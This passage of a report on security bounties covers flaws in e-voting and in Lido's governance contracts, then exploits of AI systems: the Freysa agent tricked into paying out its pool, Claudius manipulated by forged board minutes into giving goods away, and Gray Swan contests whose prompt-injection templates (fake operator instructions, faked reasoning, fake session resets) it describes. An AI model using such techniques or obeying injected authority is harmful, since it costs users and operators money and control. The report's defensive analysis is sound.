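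The terms of the trial gave outsiders little reason to take part. Officials announced the start date only three days ahead, and the legal protection for testers was unclear. Wolchok and colleagues mention no reward, so this appears to have been a public intrusion test without a bounty. The server's logs recorded only a handful of simple attempts by people outside the Michigan team. The trial was due to end three days before real voting began, which would have left little time to fix subtle flaws. If the Michigan team had not taken part, the city might well have gone ahead with the system.

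### Swiss Post's first test, 2019

Swiss Post's first public intrusion test ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019. The federal government and the cantons contributed 250,000 francs, while Swiss Post set and paid the rewards, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery. Participants were not allowed to attack the cantons, the printers of voting material or Swiss Post's other services, or to flood the servers with traffic. Attacks on voters' own computers earned a reward only if they changed a vote in a way the voter could not notice.

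The system came from the voting technology company Scytl, and its main selling point was "complete verifiability", which means that auditors can detect any manipulation of the votes as long as at least one part of the server side follows the protocol. *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019), dated 12 March, when the test was still running, showed that the system did not have this property.

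They had not enrolled in Swiss Post's programme for researchers. They downloaded an unofficial copy of the code and asked people with official access to confirm that it was genuine, so they could publish without accepting the programme's terms. Thomas Haines, who later earned a reward in Swiss Post's private bounty, and Rolf Haenni of the Bern University of Applied Sciences each found the same flaw independently.

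The flaw was in the step that keeps votes anonymous. Before the count, several servers called mixers take turns to shuffle and re-encrypt the votes, so that nobody can link a counted vote to a voter. A dishonest mixer could replace votes while shuffling, so each mixer has to publish a mathematical proof that it output the same votes it received, without revealing how it shuffled them.

### The trapdoor

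The proof relies on commitments. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: a mixer fixes a number now and reveals it later, and everyone can check that the number hasn't changed. A small example shows how this can go wrong. Take two public numbers, h and g, where g = hᵃ for some exponent a. To commit to a number m, the mixer picks a random number r and publishes

hʳ × gᵐ = h^(r + a·m)

The mixer later opens the commitment by revealing m and r, and anyone can repeat the calculation. With numbers as large as those in a real election, nobody can feasibly work out a from h and g. Without a, the mixer can't find a different pair of numbers that gives the same result. But a mixer that knows a can claim to have committed to any other number m′ by revealing

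r′ = r + a(m − m′)

because r′ + a·m′ then equals r + a·m. Suppose a is 3, m is 5 and r is 7. The exponent is 7 + 3 × 5, or 22. The mixer can open the same commitment to m′ = 2 by using r′ = 7 + 3 × 3 = 16, since 16 + 3 × 2 is also 22. The secret number a is called a trapdoor.

In the real system, one commitment covers a list of numbers, and each position in the list has its own version of g. The trick still works because the mixer works out a correction for each position and adds them up.

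Each mixer generated its own public numbers by picking random exponents and calculating a public number from each one. The mixer's program therefore held everything it needed for the trapdoor, at least briefly, and the security of the count depended on the program erasing the exponents. Auditors could not check that it had, because the public numbers look the same whether or not somebody has kept the exponents.

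Lewis and colleagues made two false proofs and published them so that others could run them through the official checks. In a simplified example, there are four votes: two for Anna, one for Ben and one for Clara. The first mixer has the random numbers that the voters' devices used to encrypt Anna's and Ben's votes. It replaces one of Anna's votes with a copy of Ben's, so that Ben wins. It then uses the trapdoor to answer the auditors' questions as if it had shuffled the original four votes.

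This attack requires a dishonest mixer and some compromised devices. Swiss Post's own requirements assumed that attackers might control voters' devices and still required that no votes be changed. Lewis and colleagues add that weak random numbers, like those that once affected Norway's internet voting system, would remove the need to compromise any device.

A dishonest last mixer doesn't need to know those random numbers, because it does the final decryption and can read the votes before it finishes its proof. If voters can support several candidates, and the number representing one of them suits the attack, the mixer can add votes for that candidate. Otherwise, it can still choose which ballots to spoil.

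### A correct proof with a false premise

Scytl had a formal security proof, and Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think it contained an error. The proof treated the shuffle as sound, relying on a result by the cryptographers Bayer and Groth, who invented this kind of shuffle proof. That result holds only if nobody knows the trapdoor. Scytl's formal model left out how the mixers generated their public numbers, so it did not cover a mixer that kept a secret exponent, even though the mixers were the people the proof was supposed to guard against.

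Lewis and colleagues thought an honest misunderstanding of a complicated protocol could explain the flaw. They also noted that anyone planting a flaw would choose one that looked accidental, and they had no evidence either way.

Stricter auditing of the old proofs would not have helped, because a false proof passed the same checks as a true one. The repair was to generate the public numbers by a published procedure, such as running a known text through a hash function, so that anyone could repeat it and see that nobody had chosen an exponent first. Swiss Post and Scytl told Lewis and colleagues that they had adopted a standard method of this kind. The researchers considered the method suitable but also wanted outsiders to examine the new code.

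The intrusion test was a poor way to look for such a flaw, because a hunter attacking from outside would have had to take over a mixer and then know which number to keep. Reading the code was much easier. Swiss Post's standing bounty now offers its largest reward for this kind of attack, and hunters can work on it from the code alone.

### The 2025 and 2026 tests

Swiss Post received 26 reports in its 2025 test, which ran from 28 July to 24 August. None concerned the cryptography or the source code. Swiss Post accepted 16 of them as informative and paid €500 for one. The person who submitted it had noticed that repeating the same failed login five times blocks a voter's card, and worried that an attacker could guess card identifiers and block other people's cards. Swiss Post replied that the block is intentional and that the identifiers are far too long to guess.

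But the hunter had found a real mistake in the documentation. The specification said that each login code would work only once, but the system enforced this only for successful logins. Swiss Post agreed to correct the text. Such reports are useful when a system's security argument rests on its specification, because the next analyst will assume the specification is true.

Swiss Post paid about 38,000 francs in total for the six findings it confirmed in July 2026, out of 85 reports. According to Dauner, one was high severity, one medium and four low. The most severe threatened only the voting server's availability, but people who can't reach the server before the deadline lose their vote unless they can use another method.

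### Lido's rule for blocking decisions

Dual Governance protects Lido's depositors, who hold stETH, from the LDO holders who vote on its decisions. According to Certora's *The Double-Edged DAO Sword*, the voting tokens of organisations like Lido are often worth much less in total than the assets those organisations control. An attacker could then profit by buying enough tokens to pass a proposal that steals the deposits. Many organisations guard against this by delaying each decision for a fixed time so that users can withdraw first. But Lido's users may have to wait in a queue of uncertain length to get their ether back, so a fixed delay might be too short.

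Dual Governance makes the delay depend on how many people object. Depositors object by locking their stETH in the escrow contract. If they lock at least 1% of all stETH, LDO holders can't carry out any decision for a while. With R as the percentage locked, the delay in days is

5 + 40 × (R − 1) / 9

for R between 1 and 10. At 5.5% it is 25 days. During the delay, LDO holders can cancel the proposal and the depositors can take their tokens back. If more than 10% is still locked after 45 days, a rage quit begins.

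In a rage quit, the escrow contract turns all the locked tokens into ether through Lido's ordinary withdrawal queue. A seven-day extension follows, so that people who had already joined the queue separately have time to claim their ether. LDO holders cannot carry out decisions until the extension ends. The objectors then wait at least another 60 days for their ether, which discourages anyone from using rage quits to paralyse Lido repeatedly.

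The designers worried about paralysis from the start. *Dual Governance mechanism design* (sam, pshe and colleagues, 2024), the 2024 version of the rules, describes a deadlock in which withdrawals stop working during a rage quit. LDO holders then can't carry out a fix, because the rage quit blocks all decisions until the withdrawals finish. The designers therefore added a Tiebreaker Committee of outsiders, who can carry out an approved decision if the system has been stuck for a year.

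### What analysts checked before launch

Few governance rules have received as much analysis before launch as this design. The security firm Certora reviewed it using TLA+, a language for describing the states a system can be in, and found two ways to block decisions.

One used a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same block of transactions. An attacker could borrow enough stETH to trigger the delay by locking it, then unlock it and repay the loan at once. Nobody could submit a proposal for the next 24 hours, while the system ended the delay. An attacker who repeated this daily would pay only transaction fees. Lido responded by requiring tokens to stay locked for a minimum time, which was five hours in the version it launched.

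The other attack could bypass the Tiebreaker Committee. Somebody with enough stETH for repeated rage quits could let the system return to normal once a year and then object again in the same block. This reset the committee's one-year clock without giving anyone time to carry out a decision. Lido added a short period after each rage quit in which approved decisions can go through.

Lido's *Dual Governance*, a note by its analysts, summarises two other groups' studies of whether the thresholds made sense. The research firm 20squares used game theory to examine the incentives of LDO holders and depositors. It found that the mechanism mostly works against plainly malicious proposals, but was less sure about proposals whose effects people dispute. It found no critical weakness, though it warned that someone might switch the delay on and off to hold up decisions.

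CollectifDAO built a simulation instead. Each simulated depositor had a stock of "health points" that fell as she became unhappy with Lido's decisions, until she left. The researchers gave these depositors the same mix of holdings as real stETH wallets and varied how quickly they reacted. They found that the threshold for a delay should be between 0.75% and 1.5%. Below that range, many more wallets could join a coordinated attack, and above it, depositors often failed to trigger the delay. For a rage quit, the range was 7.5% to 12.5%.

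Both groups studied how people would behave under Lido's written rules, looking for bad incentives and badly chosen numbers. Neither method is well suited to discovering that the code follows a different rule.

That was the job of the four code audits. OpenZeppelin found nothing above low severity. Certora and Statemind each found four medium-severity problems, and Lido says it resolved all of Statemind's and either fixed Certora's or explained why it had not. *LIP-28*, the proposal Lido put to LDO holders in May 2025, said that independent reviewers had validated the system's "full lifecycle", from the game theory to how the code handles unusual cases.

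### Which properties the verification covered

The fourth firm, Runtime Verification, produced mathematical proofs about the design in 2024 and about the code in 2025. The design proofs include a limit on how long objectors can hold up a decision, assuming that no rage quit begins. With the settings Lido chose at launch, the limit is about 48 days, made up of 45 days of delay, three days of winding down and a few hours in between.

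Runtime Verification (2024) treated rage quits separately because their length depends on how fast Ethereum processes withdrawals, which Lido's contracts can't predict. This is a sensible reason for the first part of a rage quit, but the seven-day extension runs entirely inside Lido's contracts, so the analysts could have proved a maximum length for the extension.

The firm checked the code with a tool called Kontrol. An ordinary test runs a program with particular inputs, such as a deposit of 10 ether. Kontrol treats the inputs as unknowns and follows every path the program could take, so one successful test covers all the inputs that the test's assumptions allow. However, Kontrol checks only the properties that somebody has written down.

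Runtime Verification's *Dual Governance Formal Verification* (2025) lists the properties, which cover the escrow's accounting, who may call which function and when decisions may go ahead. They again include a limit on how long a delay can last before a rage quit. One test checks that a rage quit lasts at least until the extension period has passed. Another assumes that the period has passed and checks that people then get their ether at the right time. None of the listed tests sets a maximum length for a rage quit or tries to start the extension twice.

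Certora's *Lido Dual Governance* (2025) has the same limitation in principle, because it confirms that the code is correct with respect to "the formal rules written by the Certora team".

### The step that could be repeated

On 13 July 2025, less than seven weeks after LDO holders finished voting on the May proposal, an anonymous hunter reported a flaw in the extension. Anyone could call the function that starts it. The function should have worked only once in each rage quit, but the check meant to enforce this was faulty, so every further call restarted the extension, according to Lido's *Dual Governance Security Upgrade Plan*.

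An attacker could therefore have waited six days, called the function again and gained another seven days. About 60 calls a year would have kept the rage quit going, and the attacker would have paid only the transaction fees. The extension was meant to protect objectors who were leaving, but while it was being renewed they could not have claimed their ether, and LDO holders could not have carried out any decision, including a fix for the flaw.

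The hunter's exploit broke none of the properties on Runtime Verification's list. A rage quit that never ends still satisfies the requirement to last longer than the minimum. The test that assumes the extension has finished doesn't apply, because the extension never finishes. The proofs were correct but did not cover this case. A suitable test would have been easy to write, because Kontrol can begin from any state of the contracts. The test would assume that the extension has started, call the function once more, and check that the call fails.

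This omission is more surprising because Certora's earlier review had already found two ways to block decisions, one of which could have gone on indefinitely. But its analysts were examining the design, in which the extension could start only once. The programmers knew about this limit and had tried to enforce it, but nobody seems to have treated it as a claim that needed its own proof.

Lido graded the flaw as moderate, which on its scale means that depositors' funds are not at risk. It acknowledged that the potential impact was high, but an attack was possible only during a rage quit, which requires more than 10% of all stETH. This is a fair reason to think an attack was unlikely in any given month. It is less reassuring about the system itself, because Dual Governance exists for the rare occasion when a rage quit happens.

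### Stopgap and repair

Until the repair was ready, Lido relied on its Emergency Committee. If objectors locked 1% of all stETH, well before a rage quit could begin, the committee would switch on an emergency mode. According to Lido, approved decisions would then need the committee's cooperation, and the committee could disable Dual Governance.

This stopgap would probably have worked, but for two months depositors had to trust seven named people, as well as the contracts, to protect them from LDO holders. Any serious objection during that time, including an honest one, would have put those seven in charge. It took four of them to switch on the emergency mode and five to carry out a decision. Three were listed as working on Lido, and one came from Certora, which had audited the code.

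The repair was a small change that makes the function fail if the extension already has a start time. Installing it took much longer because nobody can edit the contracts once they are in place. Lido's contributors had to deploy new ones and connect them to the rest of the system. They also had to neutralise the old version in case somebody kept using it by mistake. They raised its threshold for a rage quit to practically 100% of all stETH and cut its delays, so that anyone who locked tokens there could withdraw them immediately.

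Certora and Statemind reviewed the repair, and hunters searched the new contracts in the special competition on Immunefi and found no vulnerabilities. LDO holders began voting on 3 September, and the vote passed with about 51 million tokens in favour, or 5% of the supply, and two against. The repair then had to wait in Dual Governance like any other decision, which gave depositors a chance to object. Lido expected it to take effect on 12 September, two months after the report, and later confirmed that it had.

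Lido also paid the hunter more because the report was so clear. A bounty can add this kind of finding to an audit. One person followed a single function further than several professional teams had.

Hunters have since found similar gaps elsewhere in Lido. Lido's *[Security Bulletin] Batched Immunefi-reported Weakness Disclosure* (2026) describes three flaws that hunters reported in March 2026. One concerned vaults, which are separate pools of ether whose owners sometimes owe money to the system. A contract checked that an owner had asked to withdraw enough to cover the debt, but Ethereum may pay out far less than the owner asks for. An owner could therefore pass the check with a large request and leave almost all of the debt unpaid. Lido's contributors think AI tools helped hunters find these flaws, because the tools are good at exploring how separate components interact.

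### Three kinds of failed assumption

The failed assumptions differ in where the designers had put them:

| Case | What the designers relied on | Who could exploit it | What would have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | A file's name can't make the server do anything | Anyone able to upload a ballot | Tracing every place where a user's text reaches a command |
| Swiss Post | Nobody knows the trapdoor | A dishonest mixer | Checking each premise of the security proof against the code |
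| Lido | The extension starts only once | Anyone, once a rage quit had begun | Proving a maximum length for the extension |

Washington's designers probably didn't realise they were making an assumption. It concerned an ordinary programming detail, too low-level to come up in discussions of elections, and even a perfect proof about the encryption would not have covered it. Cryptographers had written down the assumption behind Swiss Post's system years earlier, but Scytl did not carry it over from their paper into its code. Lido's programmers wrote their assumption into the code but got it wrong, and the analysts who could have caught the error were proving other things.

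Each organisation might therefore have gained little from doing more of the same kind of work. Another simulation of depositors would not have found Lido's faulty check, and another month of attacks on Swiss Post's servers would probably not have found the trapdoor.

The cases also differ in how visible a real attack would have been. Every call to Lido's faulty function would have appeared on a public blockchain, so depositors would have known at once that somebody was trapping them, but they would have had difficulty stopping it. In Washington, officials had no independent record of the votes to compare with the forged ones, so they might have certified the result if the music hadn't alerted them. Auditors of the Swiss system would have been worse off than with no evidence, because a dishonest mixer would have left them a valid-looking proof that the count was honest.

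## What exploits of AI decision systems have shown

Engineers could trace the failures in Washington and at Lido to particular lines of code, but they can rarely do this with failures in AI systems. A model learns its behaviour from examples and its operators steer it with written instructions, so bounty hunters attack it mostly with text and images. Because these attacks can succeed while the code runs as written, the organiser has to decide what counts as a break.

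### Twitter's image cropper

Twitter used to crop pictures with a model it had trained on records of people's eye movements to predict where they would look first. In autumn 2020 a user showed that it kept cropping Barack Obama out of pictures that also contained a white politician. Twitter's own study confirmed that the model treated people unfairly, and in May 2021 the company began to show ordinary photos uncropped.

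Twitter then released the model and its code and, for a week from 30 July 2021, invited the public to find harms that its study had missed. Entrants had to explain why a harm mattered and supply code that reproduced it. The five prizes came to $7,000:

| Prize | Winner | What the entry showed |
|---|---|---|
| First, $3,500 | Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student | The model prefers faces that look young, slim, light-skinned and stereotypically feminine |
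| Second, $1,000 | HALT AI, a company | It rarely picks out people with white hair in group photos, and sometimes crops out people using wheelchairs |
| Third, $500 | Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher | It favours English text over Arabic in memes |
| Most innovative, $1,000 | Vincenzo di Cicco, a software engineer | It favours emoji with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable, $1,000 | An anonymous entrant | Adding a simple border to a picture prevents cropping |

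Kulynych generated realistic faces with different features and compared how the model ranked them. This is more informative than comparing photos of different people, whose clothes and backgrounds also differ. The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021) reports that Kulynych thought a week was too short for rigorous work and said the entry had plenty of limitations. But Kulynych thought early warnings justified these drawbacks, since harmful software might otherwise stay in use for years while somebody gathered the proof.

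Several entries examined groups that Twitter's own study had not covered, including older people, disabled people, veterans and religious groups, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*. Twitter had the model and could have run these tests itself without much difficulty, but its researchers had not thought of them.

### How much Twitter risked

In *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril praised the experiment but pointed out that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, its image cropper, which anyone could already test by posting pictures from a dummy account. The algorithms that choose what users read and which advertisements they see stayed closed. Twitter was already phasing out the cropper, so even an entry that exposed serious flaws would have done the company little harm.

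The pay was low for the amount of work. Twitter received more than 30 entries, so the prizes averaged less than $235 per entry, and about 25 entrants got nothing. A member of Twitter's ethics team said it would have taken the company a year to identify all these biases. Kayser-Bril contrasts the prizes with an average of more than $10,000 for a security bug, but that seems too high as a general figure, because typical payments at HackerOne and Google were well below it. The five winners earned about as much as many security hunters, but security hunters can move on to hundreds of other programmes, and there were almost none for people good at finding bias.

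Twitter's judges gave more points for harms that affected more people, which discouraged entrants from looking for harms to small groups such as trans people. The bias-bounty algorithm of Globus-Harris and colleagues has the same weakness. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* reports this criticism of Twitter and two others from the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies harms caused by AI. The other two are that Twitter did not publish the winners' scores, so other organisers could not see how its scoring worked in practice, and that it paid nothing to the people who had first complained about the cropper.

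For a report published in January 2022, the group's researchers had interviewed people who run security bounties. They concluded that a bounty for algorithmic harms is useful only if the organisation has staff and procedures to act on the reports it pays for. The companies that host bounties are also paid by the organisations being tested, which can usually keep the findings private. The researchers therefore wanted guaranteed public disclosure and legal protection for outsiders, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022).

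Some harms are unsuited to bounties. Kulynych's example is an algorithm that spreads clickbait because its owner wants people to stay on the site. A bounty hunter can document the harm, but the owner may regard the behaviour as a success.

### Later bias bounties

Few organisations followed Twitter in running a bias bounty. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* found five programmes up to November 2024, all American, and Twitter was still the only company to have run one on its own AI tool.

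The US Department of Defense offered $24,000 in 2024 for examples of bias in a language model. Entrants used an ordinary chat window and needed no coding experience. Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won first place with findings that included discrimination against pregnant women and a tendency to assume that senior officers were men. The department had asked for examples relevant to its own work, which probably made the results more useful than those of a general search.

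Other contests moved away from breaking systems in use. In 2022 the nonprofit Bias Buccaneers, founded by organisers of Twitter's contest, asked entrants to build a model that labelled generated faces by skin tone, age and perceived gender. Another nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, has set tasks on extremist images and on recommending sites for planting trees. These contests may train people to look for bias, but nobody has to repair a product afterwards. Humane Intelligence closed its last self-hosted bias bounty in November 2025 and planned to move the programme to Zindi, a platform for data science contests, in 2026.

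Most of the contests were open to everyone, but the winners mainly had technical backgrounds. That is a problem for a method meant to draw on the experience of people the designers overlooked. The beginners' level of Humane Intelligence's first contest asked people to spot gaps in a dataset and write prompts to fill them. Staff graded the prompts on their variety and on how many produced harmful answers.

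### Freysa and the meaning of a payment

An image cropper can treat people unfairly without anyone attacking it, but an AI agent that controls money gives people a reason to attack. Freysa, a game launched in November 2024, put an agent in charge of a pool of cryptocurrency and told it never to give the money away. Players paid a fee for each message they sent to the agent. The fees added to the pool and rose as the game went on.

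The agent turned down 481 messages before the 482nd succeeded. The player who sent it persuaded the agent that the function for paying money out was for handling money coming in, and then offered a contribution. The agent called the function to accept it, which sent the player the whole pool of about $47,000.

The player did not need to talk the agent out of its rule against giving money away, because the agent now treated the function as a way to receive money. The designers had relied on the agent to keep interpreting the function's name correctly, although any player could send it text suggesting another meaning.

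Freysa was an unusual bounty because participants paid to send each message. With $47,000 in the pool, a $470 message was worth sending only if it had more than a 1% chance of success. The fees discouraged casual attempts and made the prize grow without money from a sponsor. Charging a fee would be a poor way to test a real treasury, though, because it might deter honest hunters but wouldn't stop a thief.

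One success in 482 attempts was enough to lose the agent's only pool, even though a rate of about 0.2% would look excellent in a table of test results. For a decision that nobody can reverse, the organiser should ask how many attempts an attacker will get and how much a single success could lose. A second approval for large payments, from a person or a simple program that checked where the money was going, would have ruined this game, but it would also have made the agent's mistake harmless.

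### The newsroom shop

In November 2025 Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let The Wall Street Journal's newsroom test an AI shopkeeper. Claudius, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models and instructed to make a profit, ordered stock, set prices and talked to customers in the office chat. Nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. There was no bounty, but anyone who fooled Claudius might get free goods.

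Joanna Stern's account for the newspaper, republished by the Greek outlet To Vima, describes how they did it. One reporter, Katherine Long, used more than 140 messages to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius then announced a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, told it that charging for goods broke a company rule he had invented, and it cut every price to zero. It also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

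After a week Anthropic installed a newer model and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. For a while Claudius refused requests for discounts. Long then produced a document describing the shop as a public-benefit corporation with a duty to provide fun, along with made-up minutes of a meeting at which the board had suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed them on to Seymour, who accepted them after some discussion, and everything was free again.

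Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have failed because its context window, the text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. This could explain why its resistance weakened over long conversations. It explains the board papers less well, because even with an empty context window Claudius would have needed some way to find out who was on the board, and Stern mentions none.

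The newsroom test was not a clean experiment, because the journalists already knew what had worked on the older version when they tried the new one. The machine also had no locks or sensors, so it relied partly on customers' honesty. But the exploits are clear, because the chat recorded what people told Claudius and what it did next.

### What helped Anthropic's own shops

Anthropic had run a similar shop in its San Francisco office since earlier in the year, and later added others in New York and London. Its *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the company changed the set-up.

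Making Claudius follow a procedure was one of the most useful changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before replying. It could also see what the shop had paid for each item and collect payment before placing an order. These changes gave it facts that a customer could not simply talk it out of. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts, and a separate agent for custom clothing let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

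Seymour, the chief executive, helped much less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which lost the shop just as much money. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes this partly to both agents running on the same model and so sharing the same blind spots.

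Some of the improvement came about because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pestering Claudius for deals, not because of the design. Partly for this reason, Anthropic brought in the journalists, who soon got the prices back to zero. An organiser who sees fewer successful attacks should therefore check whether people are still attacking.

Its staff had also found problems that a profit figure would not reveal. One person claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted the claim, confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that a member of staff had won the job. Another person proposed a contract fixing the price of onions to be delivered in January. Both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

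### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

The shop was a single case, whereas the Agent Red Teaming Challenge tried to measure how often people can fool AI agents. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with sponsors that included the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, a shopping assistant had information that its user was 14 and was supposed to refuse to buy a gun. Other agents handled medical records or money.

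Participants did not know which model they were attacking. They could attack the agent directly by chatting with it, or indirectly by hiding instructions in something it would read, such as a log file. According to Gray Swan (2025), the challenge paid out $171,800 for 62,000 successful attacks out of 1.8 million attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model in every setting it faced.

An automated judge gave quick decisions, and participants could appeal to experts from the British and American AI safety institutes. This is a practical way to handle so many attempts, but participants had no reason to appeal when the judge wrongly accepted their attacks. Appeals therefore corrected only wrongful rejections, so the count of successes is probably somewhat high. The organisers used a stricter judge when they later chose attacks for a permanent test.

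*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the results, reports an average success rate of 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for indirect ones and 12.7% overall. The overall rate is hard to reconcile with 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, which is 3.4%, or with the rates for individual models, which ranged from 1.5% to 6.7% according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. The averages may count only the attempts that participants sent for judging. The gap between direct and indirect attacks is still large enough to matter, although participants chose which attacks to try and where.

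The successful attacks took a few common forms. Some imitated instructions from the agent's operator. Others imitated the model's own reasoning, so that the model appeared to have already considered and approved the request. Others included an announcement that a new session had begun, with different facts about the user. Participants could often reuse a template by changing only the harmful request. One template worked in 58% of the settings on one of Google's models and in 33% on models from two other companies.

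### The 2026 results

Gray Swan later held a three-week contest for indirect attacks only. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Each agent had an ordinary task to do for a user, which involved answering email, editing code or operating a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of text the agent would read, such as a marketing email.

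| Contest | Prizes | People | Models | Settings | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge | $171,800 | almost 2,000 | 22 | 44 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | 3.4% |
| Indirect attacks only | $40,000 | 464 | 13 | 41 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |

The two success rates are close, but the later contest used newer models and a harder winning condition. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every setting, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. A program checked the action and an AI judge scored the reply.

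This condition matters because a user who sees nothing wrong will not undo the damage. But it also lowers the reported success rates by excluding cases where the agent causes harm and then discloses it. The user may still be unable to reverse that harm, for example if the agent has wired money to a thief. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate, at 8.5%. The model took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also passed the test on its reply. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5%, but the model took the harmful action about four times as often as that.

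The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack several times before sending an attempt for judging. Of the attempts sent for judging, 12.8% succeeded, four times the rate for all attempts. Organisers should publish both figures.

If every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about eight attempts for an even chance of beating Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once, and about 140 for Claude Opus 4.5. That difference is worth having, but an attacker could easily send 140 emails. In 24 of the 37 settings used for the main results, participants never beat Claude Opus 4.5, so an owner who knew which tasks were risky could avoid most of its failures by not using it for them.

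Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. But the averages also include thousands of failed attempts by beginners, so they are not an upper bound on the chances of a skilled attacker with more than a share of $40,000 to gain.

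### Attacks that work on several models

The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The results of the 2025 challenge were similar. According to Zou in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, 15% to 50% of its attacks also worked on other models.

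This gives an organiser with a limited budget a reason to pay most for attacks on the strongest model and then try them on the others. It also gives anyone who uses several companies' models reason to doubt that they will fail at different times.

Many attacks did not work every time, even on the model they had first worked on. Some would not qualify for a bounty that requires a minimum success rate, as OpenAI's does for prompt injection.

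The rerun also included two models that had not been in the contest. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model is probably safer, but the comparison overstates its advantage, because the organisers chose some of the attacks for having beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fair comparison would give hunters the same amount of time to find new attacks on each model.

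More capable models were not reliably safer. CAISI, the US government centre that helped to analyse the data, makes the same point in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks succeeded somewhat less often against models that scored higher on a science test (a correlation of −0.31), but 13 models are too few to tell whether the relationship is real. Within the Claude family, larger models resisted attacks better.

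### Thousands of successes and a few flaws

The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of the number of flaws. In the 2026 results, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 settings and on nine models. All 63 came from one person, who described the agent's surroundings as a simulation with a control panel. The organisers had removed only exact duplicates, so an attack that differed by a single word counted as new.

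Some of Gray Swan's 2025 prizes rewarded the total number of successes and others rewarded speed, so a participant who found a good template had an incentive to use it everywhere. The results are useful for learning how widely one weakness spreads, but less useful for finding new ones. Grading for variety, as Humane Intelligence does, would help, as would offering a large prize for the first use of a method and a small one for each repeat.

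Repeated attacks may also mislead the people who repair the models. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, and warns that a larger collection may be the same attack repeated many times.

Gray Swan opened its largest contest so far in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It again concerned indirect attacks, with new settings each week until 2 November. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that in 2024 clever participants could usually beat even the best-protected chatbots within about a day, and that the most successful of them was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, told Kahn that models now resist much better and that attacking agents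 takes more technical skill, so fewer people can do it. A fall in successful attacks could therefore come from stronger models, a smaller pool of attackers or both.

### Where most attackers stop

In September 2025, HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 11 puzzles. In each one, players had to trick a protected AI system, for example into revealing a secret or giving a support ticket the wrong priority. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of the 217 active players solved the first puzzle and 34% solved the last.

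The 98% solve rate for the first puzzle leaves out anyone who tried it, failed and gave up, because Bozdemir and colleagues counted players as active only if they had solved at least one puzzle. Of all 504 people who registered, 42% solved the first puzzle, though many of the others may never have tried. The drop to 34% on the last puzzle is more informative, although some active players never opened it. Of the 170 who did, 74 (44%) solved it.

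In the last puzzle, players had to combine several steps to get private performance reviews out of a system that gave different people different levels of access. In the easier puzzles, players could often succeed by reformatting or encoding a forbidden request, because the filters looked for familiar patterns of words. Layers of protection seem to stop most people, but 72 players solved every puzzle, and a system that holds money needs to resist even the most skilled attacker.

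Some players solved the last puzzle without using the feature its designers expected them to attack. The organisers accepted these solutions because the rules defined success by the outcome. Requiring the intended route would have excluded the most interesting results.

### Checks outside the model

Many of these exploits work because the agent cannot tell who is entitled to give it instructions. Claudius treated a forged board decision like a real one, and the agents in Gray Swan's contests followed instructions in emails and web pages. Washington's ballot server had a similar flaw in how it handled file names, but a programmer could easily have fixed it. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate text they should only read from instructions they should follow, because both reach the model as one stream of words.

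Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend limiting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. For example, an assistant that summarises email doesn't need permission to delete it. To guard against false claims of authority, the operator can list who may change prices and require them to make changes through their own accounts. Long's PDF of minutes would then not have changed any prices.

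Such a list would not have protected Freysa, because the winning player was allowed to send messages and did not need to pose as anyone important. The agent misunderstood its own action, so the check has to look at the action's effect. A program can detect that $47,000 is about to leave an account, however the agent describes the transfer.

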